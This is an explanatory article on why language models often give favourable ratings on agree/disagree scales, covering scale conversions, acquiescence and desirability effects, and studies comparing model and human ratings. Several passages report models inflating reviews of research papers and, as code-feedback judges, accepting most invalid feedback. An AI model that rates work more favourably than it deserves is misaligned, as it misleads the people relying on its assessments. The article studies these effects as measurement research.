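# Why language models give favourable ratings on agree/disagree scales

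## Rating scales, response habits and how a language model answers them

Positivity bias in language models is a shift of their ratings towards the favourable end of a scale, compared with what people give or with what the rated thing deserves. A language model is a computer program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Psychologists give these programs personality questionnaires, market researchers use them as stand-ins for customers, and software developers have them grade essays, products and the output of other models. Their numerical ratings are often high, though some studies find ratings bunched around the middle of the scale, and some find a lean towards "no". The term positivity bias describes the pattern without specifying its cause. Possible causes include a habit of agreeing with any statement, a tendency to choose whatever sounds good,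 training that rewards helpfulness, and the layout of the answer options. The ratings may also be fair descriptions of how the program behaves.

### Likert items and the number of points

A Likert item, named after the American social psychologist Rensis Likert, is a statement with an ordered set of answers, such as 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). Questionnaires usually average several items on the same trait. "I am talkative" is a forward-keyed item for extraversion because agreeing with it indicates more of the trait. "I am quiet" is reverse-keyed because agreeing indicates less, so the scorer flips the answer before averaging (on a nine-point scale, by subtracting it from 10). In a forced-choice format, the respondent picks between options instead of rating each one.

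A five-point scale has two degrees of agreement above the neutral middle, a seven-point scale has three, and a nine-point scale has four. The extra steps help only if respondents can use them consistently. *Does the Number of Response Options Matter?* (2019), a study of personality questionnaires, found no gain in measurement quality beyond six options. Malhotra and Krosnick found that seven points gave more accurate measurement than three, five or nine on scales that run between opposites, such as dislike to like. *Choosing the Number of Categories in Agree–Disagree Scales* (Revilla, Saris and Krosnick, 2014) recommends five categories for agree/disagree scales because seven or eleven gave poorer data. In other research, however, nine-point ratings tracked known properties of the rated objects better than five-point ones. On balance, the human research gives little reason to expect much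 from moving to nine points.

Comparing results across scales requires a conversion. The usual linear one matches the ends of the scales to each other. From five points to nine it is

y = 1 + (x − 1) × (9 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 2x − 1,

so an average of 4.2 becomes 7.4. A cruder rule multiplies the score by 9/5. That gives 7.56, and it also turns a neutral 3 into 5.4, which on nine points looks faintly favourable. Anyone studying positivity bias has reason to check which rule a paper used.

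Even the better rule assumes that people spread their answers over both scales in the same way. Colman, Norris and Preston (1997), in *Comparing Rating Scales of Different Lengths*, call purely mathematical conversions untrustworthy for this reason. They had 227 people in England and Wales rate a shop, restaurant or transport company on both five-point and seven-point scales, and the two ratings correlated at 0.92. They recommend multiplying the five-point score by 1.47 and subtracting 0.40, which is close to the end-to-end rule for those lengths (multiply by 1.5 and subtract 0.5). Longer scales may behave differently. Dawes (2008), in *Do Data Characteristics Change According to the Number of Scale Points Used?*, asked three groups of the public eight questions by telephone, with a different scale for each group. After rescaling to a score out of ten, the five-point and seven-point averages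 agreed, but the ten-point average was 0.3 lower. A 7.4 converted from a five-point score is an estimate of what a nine-point scale would have given, and an error of a few tenths would not be surprising.

### Response habits in people

Survey researchers use the term response style for a tendency to answer in a certain way regardless of what the question says. Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with statements whatever their content, and disacquiescence is a general tendency to disagree. Extreme responding is a preference for the end points of the scale, and midpoint responding is a preference for the middle. Heavy midpoint responding is one form of scale compression, which means using a narrower part of the scale than people do. These habits can distort correlations as well as averages. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, in *Response Styles in Survey Research*, cite a study in which health consciousness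 and ethnocentrism, two attitudes with no obvious connection, correlated at 0.28 before correction for response styles and 0.02 after. They also cite a finding that midpoint responding emerges once a scale offers nine or more categories, which applies directly to the nine-point format.

Social desirability bias is a different kind of habit because it depends on an item's content. Respondents choose the answer that makes them look good. Bäckström and Björklund (2013), in *Social desirability in personality inventories*, found that the average rating of a personality item rises roughly linearly with the item's desirability. They attribute this to both flattering or unflattering wording and respondents' wish to look good. They also showed that undergraduates could rewrite items in more neutral terms and the questionnaire would still work.

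How strongly people acquiesce is disputed. Zena (2021), in an article for the website Clearer Thinking, cites an estimate that the habit affects 10 to 20% of research participants, but reports an experiment that found much less. In the experiment, 703 people in the United States took a personality test with six answers, scored from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). The average answer was 0.34, on the agreeing side. In a regression, a statistical method for separating the contributions of several factors, each step up in an item's desirability, from undesirable to neutral or from neutral to desirable, added 0.9 to agreement. The remaining agreement, which acquiescence could explain, was 0.2, or about 3% of the scale's range. The plain averages in the same article rise less, from −0.2 for undesirable items to 0.36 for desirable ones, so the 0.9 is better evidence of the effect's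 direction than of its size. On 15 pairs of opposites, such as "I tell the truth" and "I tell a lot of lies", the overall average was 0.03, almost neutral.

Two features of this experiment limit what it can show. People who say they tell the truth may be right, and Zena concedes that the data cannot separate flattery from accuracy. The respondents were also anonymous and online, with no interviewer to please. According to Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, acquiescence is higher in telephone surveys than in web or paper ones, it grows when respondents are under mental strain, and most studies find more of it among people with less education. Acquiescence can be very large on unfamiliar political claims. When pollsters show half of a sample a rumour and the other half its negation, the two estimates of how many people believe the rumour sometimes differ by tens of percentage points.

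Other results cast doubt on the usual ways of detecting acquiescence. Wessman (2023), in *Investigating acquiescence response bias in a few Swedish questions*, found that questions with answers tailored to their subject ("very good" to "very bad", say) drew more positive replies than agree/disagree questions, the opposite of what we would expect if agree/disagree wording invites agreement. Giving the same answer to a statement and its reverse doesn't prove carelessness either. *Why Do People Agree With Both Regular and Reversed Items?* points out that a person of average height can sensibly reject both "I am tall" and "I am short". Acquiescence in people is probably real, small for clear statements about oneself, and larger when the respondent has no settled answer.

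### From a prompt to a number

Experiments can test whether language models have the same habits, and these experiments depend on how a model arrives at a rating. A typical prompt contains an instruction, the statement, the meaning of the numbers and a request to reply with one digit. The program splits this text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The digits 1 to 9 are usually single tokens, whereas a rating such as 85 may take two. So when the model answers, it computes a probability for each of the nine digits, plus some probability for replies that are not digits.

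A setting called temperature governs how the program turns those probabilities into a choice. If z(i) is the raw score that the model assigns to token i, and T is the temperature, the probability of choosing that token is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens j. Suppose, to invent some figures, that at a temperature of 1 the model gives 15% to the digit 6, 50% to 7, 30% to 8 and 5% to 9. The average rating is then 7.25. At a temperature of 0.5 the share of the 7 grows to 68% and the average slips to 7.20. Close to zero, the program returns 7 practically every time. Temperature hardly moves the average here, but it has a large effect on the spread.

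Researchers can compute the average rating from the model's probabilities, or they can run the same prompt many times and average the answers. Some companies do not release the probabilities, so researchers have to sample those companies' models repeatedly. Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. The digit then depends on that reasoning, which varies from run to run, so a single reading of the probabilities does not capture all the variation. A hundred answers to one prompt describe one respondent's distribution, so it is a mistake to compare their spread with that of a human population as if they came from a hundred respondents.

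Training also affects these probabilities. A base model is trained only to predict text. A chat model is trained further to act as an assistant, normally with human feedback, which rewards answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. A chat model asked to rate the statement "I often feel blue" could reply that the question does not apply to it, but a prompt that requires a single digit rules that reply out. Instruction-following pressure is the push, from training and prompt together, to give a cooperative answer in the requested form instead of declining or objecting. A model may also have an answer prior, which is a preference for a particular option, label or number independent of the question's content.

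Ratings also depend on who the prompt says is answering. Without further instructions, the "I" in "I am talkative" refers to the assistant, if it refers to anything. A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a described person, such as a retired farmer in Ohio, and the model calculates its probabilities from text that includes this description. To simulate a population, researchers write many such descriptions and collect an answer for each, so that the variation comes from the personas as well as from temperature. High ratings from the farmer show how the model portrays farmers, but are weak evidence about the ratings it gives as itself.

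*Who Is ChatGPT?* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced PsychoBench, an early example of questionnaire research on models, which combines thirteen established psychological questionnaires. The researchers gave it to five models, all now long out of date, including GPT-4 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2. They also assigned roles to models as one check on whether the questionnaires measure anything valid in a program. The answer formats range from yes/no to a nine-point scale, which is used in a twelve-item test of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. The human comparison group for that test was 470 American psychology undergraduates, while the group for another was pupils at Chinese high schools. Whether a model's rating counts as "more favourable than people's" depends partly on which people it is compared with.

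### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a respondent, human or machine, rates statements on nine points according to the rule

rating = 5 + a + d·v + t·k.

The 5 is the neutral midpoint, a is acquiescence, d is the effect of desirability and t is the respondent's actual trait level. The sign v is +1 for desirable wording and −1 for undesirable wording, and k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. This example uses made-up values of a = 1, d = 2 and t = 0.5.

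Desirability and keying can vary separately because language has flattering and unflattering words for the same conduct. In *Construct-irrelevant item attributes*, Widhiarso, Steyer and Perossa (2025) catalogue wording features that change people's answers without belonging to the trait under study. If the trait is a readiness to spend money, there is an adjective for each of the four combinations of desirable or undesirable wording and positive or negative keying.

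| Item | Wording (v) | Keying (k) | Calculation | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am generous" | desirable (+1) | forward (+1) | 5 + 1 + 2 + 0.5 | 8.5 |
| "I am extravagant" | undesirable (−1) | forward (+1) | 5 + 1 − 2 + 0.5 | 4.5 |
| "I am thrifty" | desirable (+1) | reverse (−1) | 5 + 1 + 2 − 0.5 | 7.5 |
| "I am stingy" | undesirable (−1) | reverse (−1) | 5 + 1 − 2 − 0.5 | 3.5 |

Averaging the ratings recovers a, d and t. The mean of all four ratings is 6. The positive and negative values of v and k cancel in this mean, so subtracting the midpoint of 5 leaves a = 1. The two desirable items average 8 and the two undesirable ones average 4, and half the difference is d = 2. The forward-keyed items average 6.5 and the reverse-keyed ones average 5.5, and half the difference is t = 0.5.

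If a questionnaire contains only desirable, forward-keyed items, a researcher can conclude from a score of 8.5 only that a + d + t = 3.5. The same score could come from a respondent who agrees with everything (a = 3.5), one who only endorses what sounds good (d = 3.5), or one who really is that generous with money (t = 3.5), with the other two terms at zero in each case. Adding more items of the same kind makes the score more precise but doesn't separate these causes.

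Reverse-keyed items solve only part of the problem. *Measuring single constructs by single items* describes the usual practice of keying half the items each way so that acquiescence cancels out. But in many questionnaires the forward-keyed items are also the flattering ones, as with "I am reliable" and "I am careless". That leaves only the cells with 8.5 and 3.5. Their mean is still 6, which gives the correct a, but half their difference is 2.5, which is the sum of d and t. Such a questionnaire can detect acquiescence but can't separate a wish to look good from good character.

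The arithmetic also depends on the rule being right. *Measuring single constructs by single items* considers it unlikely that acquiescence is equally strong for both kinds of item, especially when the reverse-keyed ones contain a "not". The scale also stops at 9, so if d were 3 and the first item called for 9.5, the respondent could give only 9, and the estimate of a would drop from 1 to about 0.88. Scale compression that halved every distance from the midpoint would halve all three estimates. A simple preference for high digits, which is one kind of answer prior, would look like agreement in the estimate of a unless the researcher also ran the items with the numbering reversed.

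## How models' ratings compare with people's

The values of a, d and t are unknown for real models, so researchers usually begin more simply, by comparing the average and spread of a model's ratings with those of people who rated the same things. An average of 6.4 out of 10 is high for papers that human reviewers gave 5.1, though it might look moderate on its own. The spread matters too, because a model could match people's average while giving every paper the same score. Researchers have studied ratings of food, research papers, letter writers, politicians, short videos and medical drawings. The models in these studies date from 2023 to 2026, and newer ones have since surpassed all of them.

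### Recipes and research papers

In *The Potential Use of ChatGPT as a Sensory Evaluator of Chocolate Brownies*, Torrico (2025) had ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, rate 15 brownie recipes that existed only on paper. Variants of a base recipe changed its proportions, used common substitutes or contained odd ingredients such as mealworm powder and fish oil. A first prompt told ChatGPT to act as an experienced taster, pretend to eat the brownie and describe it without naming the ingredients. A second prompt gave it that description and asked for a quality score from 0 (very poor) to 10 (very high). The scores ranged from 8.5 to 9.5. The odd recipes covered that whole range and the others scored between 9.0 and 9.5, but the difference was not statistically significant.

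The study had no human panel, so it can't show how people would score a mealworm brownie, though Torrico expects that real consumers might dislike some of the recipes. The procedure also favours high scores. The second prompt contained only ChatGPT's own description of the brownie, not the recipe, and sentiment software found 12 to 23 positive terms in the descriptions against 4 to 8 negative ones. A fair reader might also score such a description highly, so the inflation may come from the description rather than from how ChatGPT uses the scale. Torrico suspects that the positive language comes from the training text, since most writing about food is favourable. In the University of Illinois' *Brownie points for ChatGPT's food analysis skills*, Torrico proposes using ChatGPT to narrow down recipes before a consumer panel tastes them, but scores within one point of each other would not help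 much with that.

Research papers allow a proper comparison because conferences keep their reviewers' scores. In *GUIDE*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) built a system that advises researchers on their ideas and tested it on 1,000 submissions to ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The table summarises the ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, given by human reviewers, three general-purpose models and GUIDE-7B, a small model they trained on reviewers' judgements. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation (SD), gives the spread in points on the scale.

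| Evaluator | Mean | Variance | SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 5.13 | 1.46 | 1.21 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.40 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| QwQ-32B | 6.17 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.04 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| GUIDE-7B | 5.81 | 0.22 | 0.47 |

The general-purpose models' average ratings were 0.9 to 1.3 points above the reviewers'. If GPT-4o-mini's ratings follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between 5.8 and 7.0. Training on human judgements brought GUIDE-7B's average closer to the reviewers' but did not widen the spread of its ratings. In two of the paper's examples, reviewers gave one submission 3.5 and the other 7.5, while the automated ratings were 5.8 and 6.3. Adding instructions about novelty lowered the weaker submission's rating to 4.9, closer to the reviewers' 3.5, but adding instructions about experimental soundness lowered the stronger one's to 5.2, further from their 7.5.

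Each model wrote reviews, and a separate small program calculated these ratings from the reviews and the papers' abstracts and claimed contributions. The ratings have decimals, so they are presumably averages over the ten probabilities that the program calculates, and such averaging in itself narrows the spread. The models also saw summaries of four parts of each paper, whereas conference reviewers had the whole text, including weak experiments. The gap of about one point is therefore decent evidence that the models' reviews were more favourable than people's, but weaker evidence about how a model fills in a scale.

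Although the ratings fell within a narrow band, they were still informative. The conference accepted 47.7% of the papers GPT-4o-mini rated in the top 30%, compared with 31.9% of the full set.

GPT-4o-mini's result reversed when the procedure changed. Liu and colleagues also ran the reviewing component of AI Scientist, an automated research system. This component reads the full paper over several rounds and decides whether to accept it. With it, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 85.4% of the papers and QwQ-32B accepted 69.2%, both far too many, while GPT-4.1-nano accepted 17.1%, which is too few. GPT-4o-mini, which has the highest average in the table, tended to reject everything, so Liu and colleagues replaced it. A fixed habit of approval could not produce both its high average and these rejections.

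### Letter writers, politicians and "Person X"

*Can ChatGPT read who you are?* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2023), one of the earliest comparisons, used letters by 155 Czech speakers, each of whom wrote a job application, a holiday letter, a complaint and an apology. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) scored each letter's writer on the five broad traits that personality psychologists usually measure: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Two people scored the same letters, and the writers filled in a questionnaire about themselves.

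On extraversion, scored from 0 to 4, the letter writers rated themselves at 2.19 on average, with a standard deviation (SD) of 1.03. The two human raters averaged 2.35 and 2.15. ChatGPT averaged between 2.65 and 2.90, depending on which of four prompts it received, and its SD was between 0.44 and 0.70. Of the 168 letters by people low in extraversion, ChatGPT placed at most 13 in the low range, and none with one of the prompts. The human raters placed 57 and 32 there. On neuroticism, where a high score is unflattering, ChatGPT missed most of the high scorers. It recognised between 11 and 62 of the 200 letters by highly neurotic people, while the human raters recognised 120 and 81.

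Derner and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT had a positivity bias on all five traits, but the averages they report do not show it consistently. On openness, three of the four prompts gave lower averages than the letter writers gave themselves. On agreeableness, ChatGPT's averages of 2.74 to 2.83 were close to the self-ratings (2.73) but well above the ratings from two strangers who read the letters (2.40 and 2.09). Whether ChatGPT flattered the writers on agreeableness therefore depends on whether the self-ratings or the strangers' ratings are more accurate. Part of the narrow spread in ChatGPT's scores is an artefact, because each score is an average of five answers, rounded to a whole number.

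Models rate some leaders unfavourably. In March 2025, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, asked four models to rate countries and leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). They collected 10,000 sets of answers from Mistral, 5,000 from GPT-4o (which the paper also calls GPT-4o-mini), 3,000 from Grok and 1,200 from DeepSeek. All four models rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy above neutral and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump below it. Russia and China received the lowest ratings among the countries. Every model except DeepSeek, which is Chinese, rated Xi Jinping below neutral. DeepSeek's average rating for Xi was 1.64 points above Grok's and 1.06 above Mistral's.

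Chang and colleagues collected no answers from people and say that they do not claim the models reflect human attitudes, so their study cannot show whether a favourable rating of Macron is inflated. But the same prompt can draw both favourable and unfavourable ratings from the same model, which would not happen if the model approved of everything it was asked about. These opinions most likely come from the training text, and Chang and colleagues point to Western news coverage in particular. DeepSeek also rated Xi and China higher in Chinese than in English.

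A second experiment in the same paper did find a lean towards praise. Chang and colleagues told GPT-4o and DeepSeek how favourably to regard each leader, then asked how far they agreed with false statements that either glorified the leader (Putin rides bears) or attacked the leader (Biden stole the 2020 election). The more favourable the assigned attitude, the more both models agreed with the glorifying statements. An unfavourable attitude should have raised agreement with the attacks by a similar amount, but it raised GPT-4o's agreement much less, and DeepSeek's ratings of the attacks on Xi and Macron hardly changed. Chang and colleagues attribute this mainly to guardrails, the rules and training that keep a model from producing toxic claims. On that account, the lean arose because the models held back from agreeing with attacks, not because they agreed too readily with praise.

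Models gave their lowest ratings of all to a statement by an imaginary speaker. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) repeated a 2019 experiment in which people read that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, and that "Person X" then said the man was more likely to be a doctor than the woman. Respondents rated this statement from 1 to 7 for how intelligent, accurate, fair and just it was. The 348 people in the original experiment gave median ratings (the middle answer when all are put in order) of 3 to 4. GPT-4o's median was 2 on every item, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 1. Each model answered 840 times at a temperature of 1. Claude gave a 1 for fairness and justice every time, for accuracy 99.6% of the time and for intelligence 96.3% of the time.

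Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy because the models had just used the sex ratio of pilots in a similar problem of their own. The low accuracy rating can be defended, though the bottom rating for intelligence is harder to justify. In a separate experiment in the same paper, both models almost always put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. If that were true, anyone who had performed surgery would certainly be a doctor, and Person X would be wrong that the man was more likely to be one.

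The models were also less sensitive than people to the details of the case. When the example was about butchers, firefighters or construction workers, people's disapproval weakened, and for construction workers it was no longer statistically significant. The models' disapproval stayed strong for all three. In another version, respondents could give Person X up to 30 cents. Claude gave nothing to a Person X who thought the man was more likely to be a doctor and 15 cents to one who thought both were equally likely. GPT-4o gave 14 and 15 cents respectively, so its low rating had almost no effect on the payment.

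### Short videos and clock drawings

A statement about men, women and surgery touches on a moral norm, which may explain why it got the lowest rating. Most Instagram videos don't, but models can still rate them low. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies*, Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed short videos to 673 adults in the United States. Each person rated two videos from 1 to 7 on 17 pairs of opposites, such as boring to exciting, weak to powerful impact, and ordinary to novel. The researchers then gave the same videos to two models that process video and sound, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Omni, with persona prompts that gave each participant's age, sex, ethnicity, education, income and level of sensation-seeking.

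People averaged 3.51 with an SD of 1.43, while Gemini averaged 2.66. Reversing the order of the opposites did not remove this gap, so a preference for low digits cannot explain it. Qwen averaged about 3.9 with an SD of 0.82, close to the midpoint of 4. The high end of these items means stimulating, which is not quite the same as good, but "exciting" and "creative" are compliments, so Gemini's ratings were less favourable than people's.

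Neither model predicted individuals well. Agreement between a person and the matching simulated person, on a measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.14 for both models. Agreement between two people with similar profiles who watched the same video was 0.29. Gemini preserved some of the order of people's ratings, with a correlation of 0.38, against 0.24 for Qwen. Shuffling the profiles, so that each simulated person had someone else's description, cut Gemini's agreement to 0.02 but left Qwen's almost unchanged at 0.12. Qwen's ratings evidently depended on the video and very little on the description.

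Adding three example videos with real people's ratings to the prompt improved agreement modestly, to 0.23 for Gemini and 0.19 for Qwen. Asking for step-by-step reasoning widened the spread of ratings somewhat but lowered both models' averages further. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that people rate such videos on a quick impression, while written reasoning makes a model simulating a viewer respond like an analyst.

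Scores for clock drawings have something closer to a right answer. Doctors screen for dementia by asking a patient to draw a clock showing ten past eleven. The drawings are scored from 0 (unrecognisable as a clock) to 5 (an accurate clock). Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, picked 597 drawings from a large study of older Americans so that each of the six scores was about equally common. They gave GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet a written description of each score and asked them to rate the drawings.

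GPT-5 was within one point of the human score for 92% of the drawings, but it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0. Of the 100 that people had scored 5, it gave 60 a 4 and only 22 a 5. It could award a 5, since it also gave one to 26 drawings that people had scored 4.

Some of this pull towards the middle arises because the scale has ends. A rater who misjudges a drawing that deserves 0 can only score it too high, and one who misjudges a 5 can only score it too low. One can estimate the rest by comparing GPT-5 with an image-recognition program that Zhang and colleagues trained on thousands of scored drawings. The program erred towards the centre on 25.6% of the drawings and GPT-5 on 34.0%, which is a real difference but a smaller one than the counts at the two ends suggest.

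Zhang and colleagues tried two ways to improve GPT-5's scoring. Adding thirty scored examples to the prompt, five for each level, raised the share of 5s it scored correctly from 22% to 52%, but the share of 0s only from 35% to 41%. Removing the medical vocabulary, in case it was making the model cautious, worsened the scoring, and GPT-5 recognised only 5% of the perfect clocks.

The other three models also tended to score drawings more harshly than people did. In screening, a score of 3 or lower counts as a sign of impairment. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such a score to 72% of the drawings that people had scored 4 or 5, Claude 4 Sonnet to 69% and GPT-5.4 to 55%. The models made the reverse error, giving a 4 or 5 to a drawing that people had scored 3 or lower, in 1% to 4% of cases. A positivity bias would have produced the opposite pattern.

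### What exists on nine points

None of these studies used a nine-point scale. Most published evidence on how models answer agree/disagree items comes from scales of five or seven points. The twelve-item test in PsychoBench does use nine points, but its results are for models from 2023.

Psychologists have collected nine-point ratings of thousands of single words for valence (how pleasant the meaning is) and arousal (how exciting or calming it is), and researchers now ask models for the same ratings. In *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024), GPT-4o estimated the valence of 13,914 English words that people had rated on this scale. Its estimates correlated with the human averages at 0.90, nearly as high as the 0.92 correlation between those averages and a second set of human ratings. According to the paper, however, the distributions of the model's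 and people's ratings "differ considerably".

A model's ratings can correlate highly with people's and still show a positivity bias, because a correlation ignores the ratings' average level and spread. If a model's ratings were the human ratings with their distance from the midpoint halved and two points added, the correlation would be 1. A high correlation therefore supports using a model to rank words from unpleasant to pleasant, but it doesn't show whether the model has a positivity bias.

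The way researchers extract a model's rating on a nine-point scale can also change the rating. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) recorded both the most probable digit for each word and the average of all the digits weighted by their probabilities. In an invented example, a model gives 45% to the digit 7, 15% to 6 and 40% to 5. The most probable digit is 7 but the weighted average is 6.05, so reporting only the most probable digit would make the model look almost a full point more favourable.

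The direction of the scale also complicates the comparison. The arousal prompt in *Psycholinguistic Word Features* runs from 1 (very unarousing) to 9 (very arousing). The arousal prompt in *Machine individuality* (2026) runs from 1 (excited) to 9 (calm), because the original human study of 13,915 words used that order. The researchers then subtracted each answer from 10. This difference in direction is useful because putting the same words through both prompts would reveal any preference for high digits regardless of what they mean.

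Food researchers commonly measure how much people like a food on a nine-point scale from "dislike extremely" to "like extremely". The review *Sensory acceptability of biofortified foods and food products* notes that tasters tend to avoid the end points, which leaves fewer usable categories and can crowd the ratings of popular foods together near the top. A row of 8s from a model would therefore show a tendency peculiar to models only if people had rated the same foods lower.

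### Spread and direction

The end-to-end conversion puts the main results on a common nine-point scale. The converted figures are estimates, and they are means unless marked otherwise.

| What was rated | Original scale | People, on 1–9 | Models, on 1–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brownie recipes | 0–10 | no data | 7.8 to 8.6 (range of scores, GPT-3.5) |
| Research papers | 1–10 | 4.7 (SD 1.1) | 5.5 to 5.8 (SD 0.3 to 0.5; three models) |
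| Extraversion of letter writers | 0–4 | 5.4 by themselves, 5.3 and 5.7 by raters | 6.3 to 6.8 (GPT-3.5, four prompts) |
| Person X's statement | 1–7 | medians 3.7 to 5 | medians 2.3 (GPT-4o) and 1 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Short videos | 1–7 | 4.3 (SD 1.9) | 3.2 (Gemini 3 Flash), 4.9 (SD 1.1, Qwen 3 Omni) |

Apart from the brownies, even the inflated averages are modest. The models rated research papers less than one point above neutral on average, which counts as inflated only because reviewers' average rating was slightly below neutral.

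In nearly every study, models' ratings vary less than people's. Claude's 840 identical ratings of Person X's fairness come from one respondent, so there is no reason to expect them to vary as a population's would. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) found that twenty runs of GPT-4o varied less than human raters did when rating words and pictures, although the prompt asked for the full range of the scale. Such uniformity between runs is a problem for simulating a population, but it doesn't show that the model uses the scale badly.

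The narrow spread in ratings of research papers and clock drawings is a more serious problem because it is between different items. A bad paper and a good one, or an unrecognisable clock and a perfect one, get scores that are closer together than they should be. This is scale compression in the full sense, and it makes the rating less useful even to someone who needs only one opinion.

Compression can also pass for positivity. Suppose a model moves every human rating h towards the midpoint m by the rule

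model's rating = m + c(h − m),

with c between 0 and 1. Its average then differs from people's average by (1 − c) times the distance from people's average up to the midpoint. Where people are below the midpoint on average, the model looks generous, and where they are above it, the model looks harsh, although it has no preference for either end. Qwen's video ratings fit this account. People averaged 3.51, the midpoint was 4, and Qwen's 3.9 lies between the two.

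Compression cannot move an average past the midpoint or away from it. Liu and colleagues' reviewers averaged 5.13 on a scale whose midpoint is 5.5, while the models averaged between 6.04 and 6.40. Gemini's video ratings and both models' ratings of Person X were lower than people's and further from the midpoint. Something besides compression raised the ratings for research papers and lowered those for the videos and Person X.

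## The acquiescence explanation: models agree with whatever statement they are given

Acquiescence is the simplest explanation for ratings that compression can't account for. If a model tends to agree with any statement, it will rate itself as talkative when given "I am talkative" and as quiet when given "I am quiet". It will also tend to accept claims about other things, such as that a piece of work is correct. The term a represented this habit in the invented example with generous and stingy spenders. Researchers can test the explanation by reversing a statement and checking whether the model still agrees, as it should if the explanation is right.

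### Agreement with opposite statements

The best-known evidence comes from *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023). Sühr, Samadi and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 a 50-item personality questionnaire with five answer options, without any persona, and compared their answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken it online.

Their measure, which they call agree bias, starts by flipping the reverse-keyed items. If s is the answer to an item, from 1 to 5, the corrected score c is

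c = s for a forward-keyed item, and c = 6 − s for a reverse-keyed item.

The agree bias is then

agree bias = (average c of the forward-keyed items) − (average c of the reverse-keyed items).

A consistent introvert might answer 2 to "I am talkative" and 4 to "I am quiet". The second answer flips to 2, so the difference between the two, the agree bias, is 0. A program that always answers 5 gets 5 on the forward-keyed items and 1 on the reverse-keyed ones after flipping, so its agree bias is 4, the maximum. A program that always answers 3 has an agree bias of 0, so the measure doesn't detect midpoint responding.

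If F and R are the average answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items before any flipping, the agree bias is F − (6 − R), which simplifies to F + R − 6. Half of this is the distance from the neutral 3 to the average of F and R, so an agree bias of 1.5 means that the average was 3.75, or 0.75 above neutral. Converting from five points to nine doubles every distance from the midpoint, so the same bias corresponds to a = 1.5 on the nine-point scale.

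People's agree bias averaged close to 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, which was higher than 89% of people, a suggestive but not statistically significant difference. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored about 1.5, and fewer than one person in 200 had a bias that large. On a nine-point scale, acquiescence would have added about half a point to GPT-4's ratings and one and a half points to those of the other two models, enough to turn a neutral 5 into a 6.5.

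Some of this could be social desirability, if the reverse-keyed items are less unflattering than the forward-keyed ones are flattering.

In a second experiment, Sühr and colleagues had the same models answer another personality questionnaire as a range of personas, 100 times in each of several set-ups. They used a statistical method that groups items whose answers rise and fall together. People who agree more with a forward-keyed item agree less with a reverse-keyed item for the same trait. GPT-4's answers showed this pattern only to a limited extent, and those of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did not show it. Changing the persona did not reliably move the models' answers to opposite statements in opposite directions, which is what we would expect if their answers depended little on which way a statement was keyed.

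### Judges that accept too much

Developers often use one model to check another's work, and here too the checking model is given a claim to accept or reject. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Beyond Consensus*, using 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen models wrote feedback to help the students fix their mistakes, and the same models then judged each piece of feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models.

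Most of the fourteen judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of the invalid feedback (53.5%), but it also accepted the smallest share of the valid feedback (83.8%).

High overall accuracy can hide this problem because only about 7.5% of the labelled feedback was invalid. Let g be the true share of valid feedback, p the share of valid feedback that a judge accepts, and n the share of invalid feedback that it rejects. The judge then accepts a share of

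g·p + (1 − g)·(1 − n).

With g = 0.925, p = 0.96 and n = 0.25, the judge accepts 94.4% of the feedback, about two percentage points above the true valid share of 92.5%. If half the feedback were invalid, the same judge would accept 85.5%, overestimating the valid share by more than 35 points. A judge could therefore seem reliable when tested on mostly valid feedback but be far too lenient when much of the feedback is invalid.

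Jain and colleagues tried three corrections. For each, they estimated the share of every model's feedback that was valid, and reported the largest error for any one model. The worst single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points.

- **Majority vote.** Taking the verdict of most judges reduced the largest error to 14.8 points. About 10% of the judges' verdicts were missing or unusable, and repairing many of them brought the error down to 4.8.
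- **Minority veto.** Rejecting any feedback that at least four of the fourteen judges called invalid reduced the error to 2.8 points. This rule caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote.
- **Regression.** A statistical model estimated g for each writer and p and n for each judge, using the formula above and some of the human labels. With labels for five of the six writers, the largest error averaged 1.2 points. Without any labels it was 15.8.

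The choice of four votes also depended on the human labels, so neither of the two better corrections works without them. The veto gives a better estimate of how often a model's feedback is valid, but it still let through more than two-thirds of the invalid feedback, so it is a poor way to judge a particular piece of feedback.

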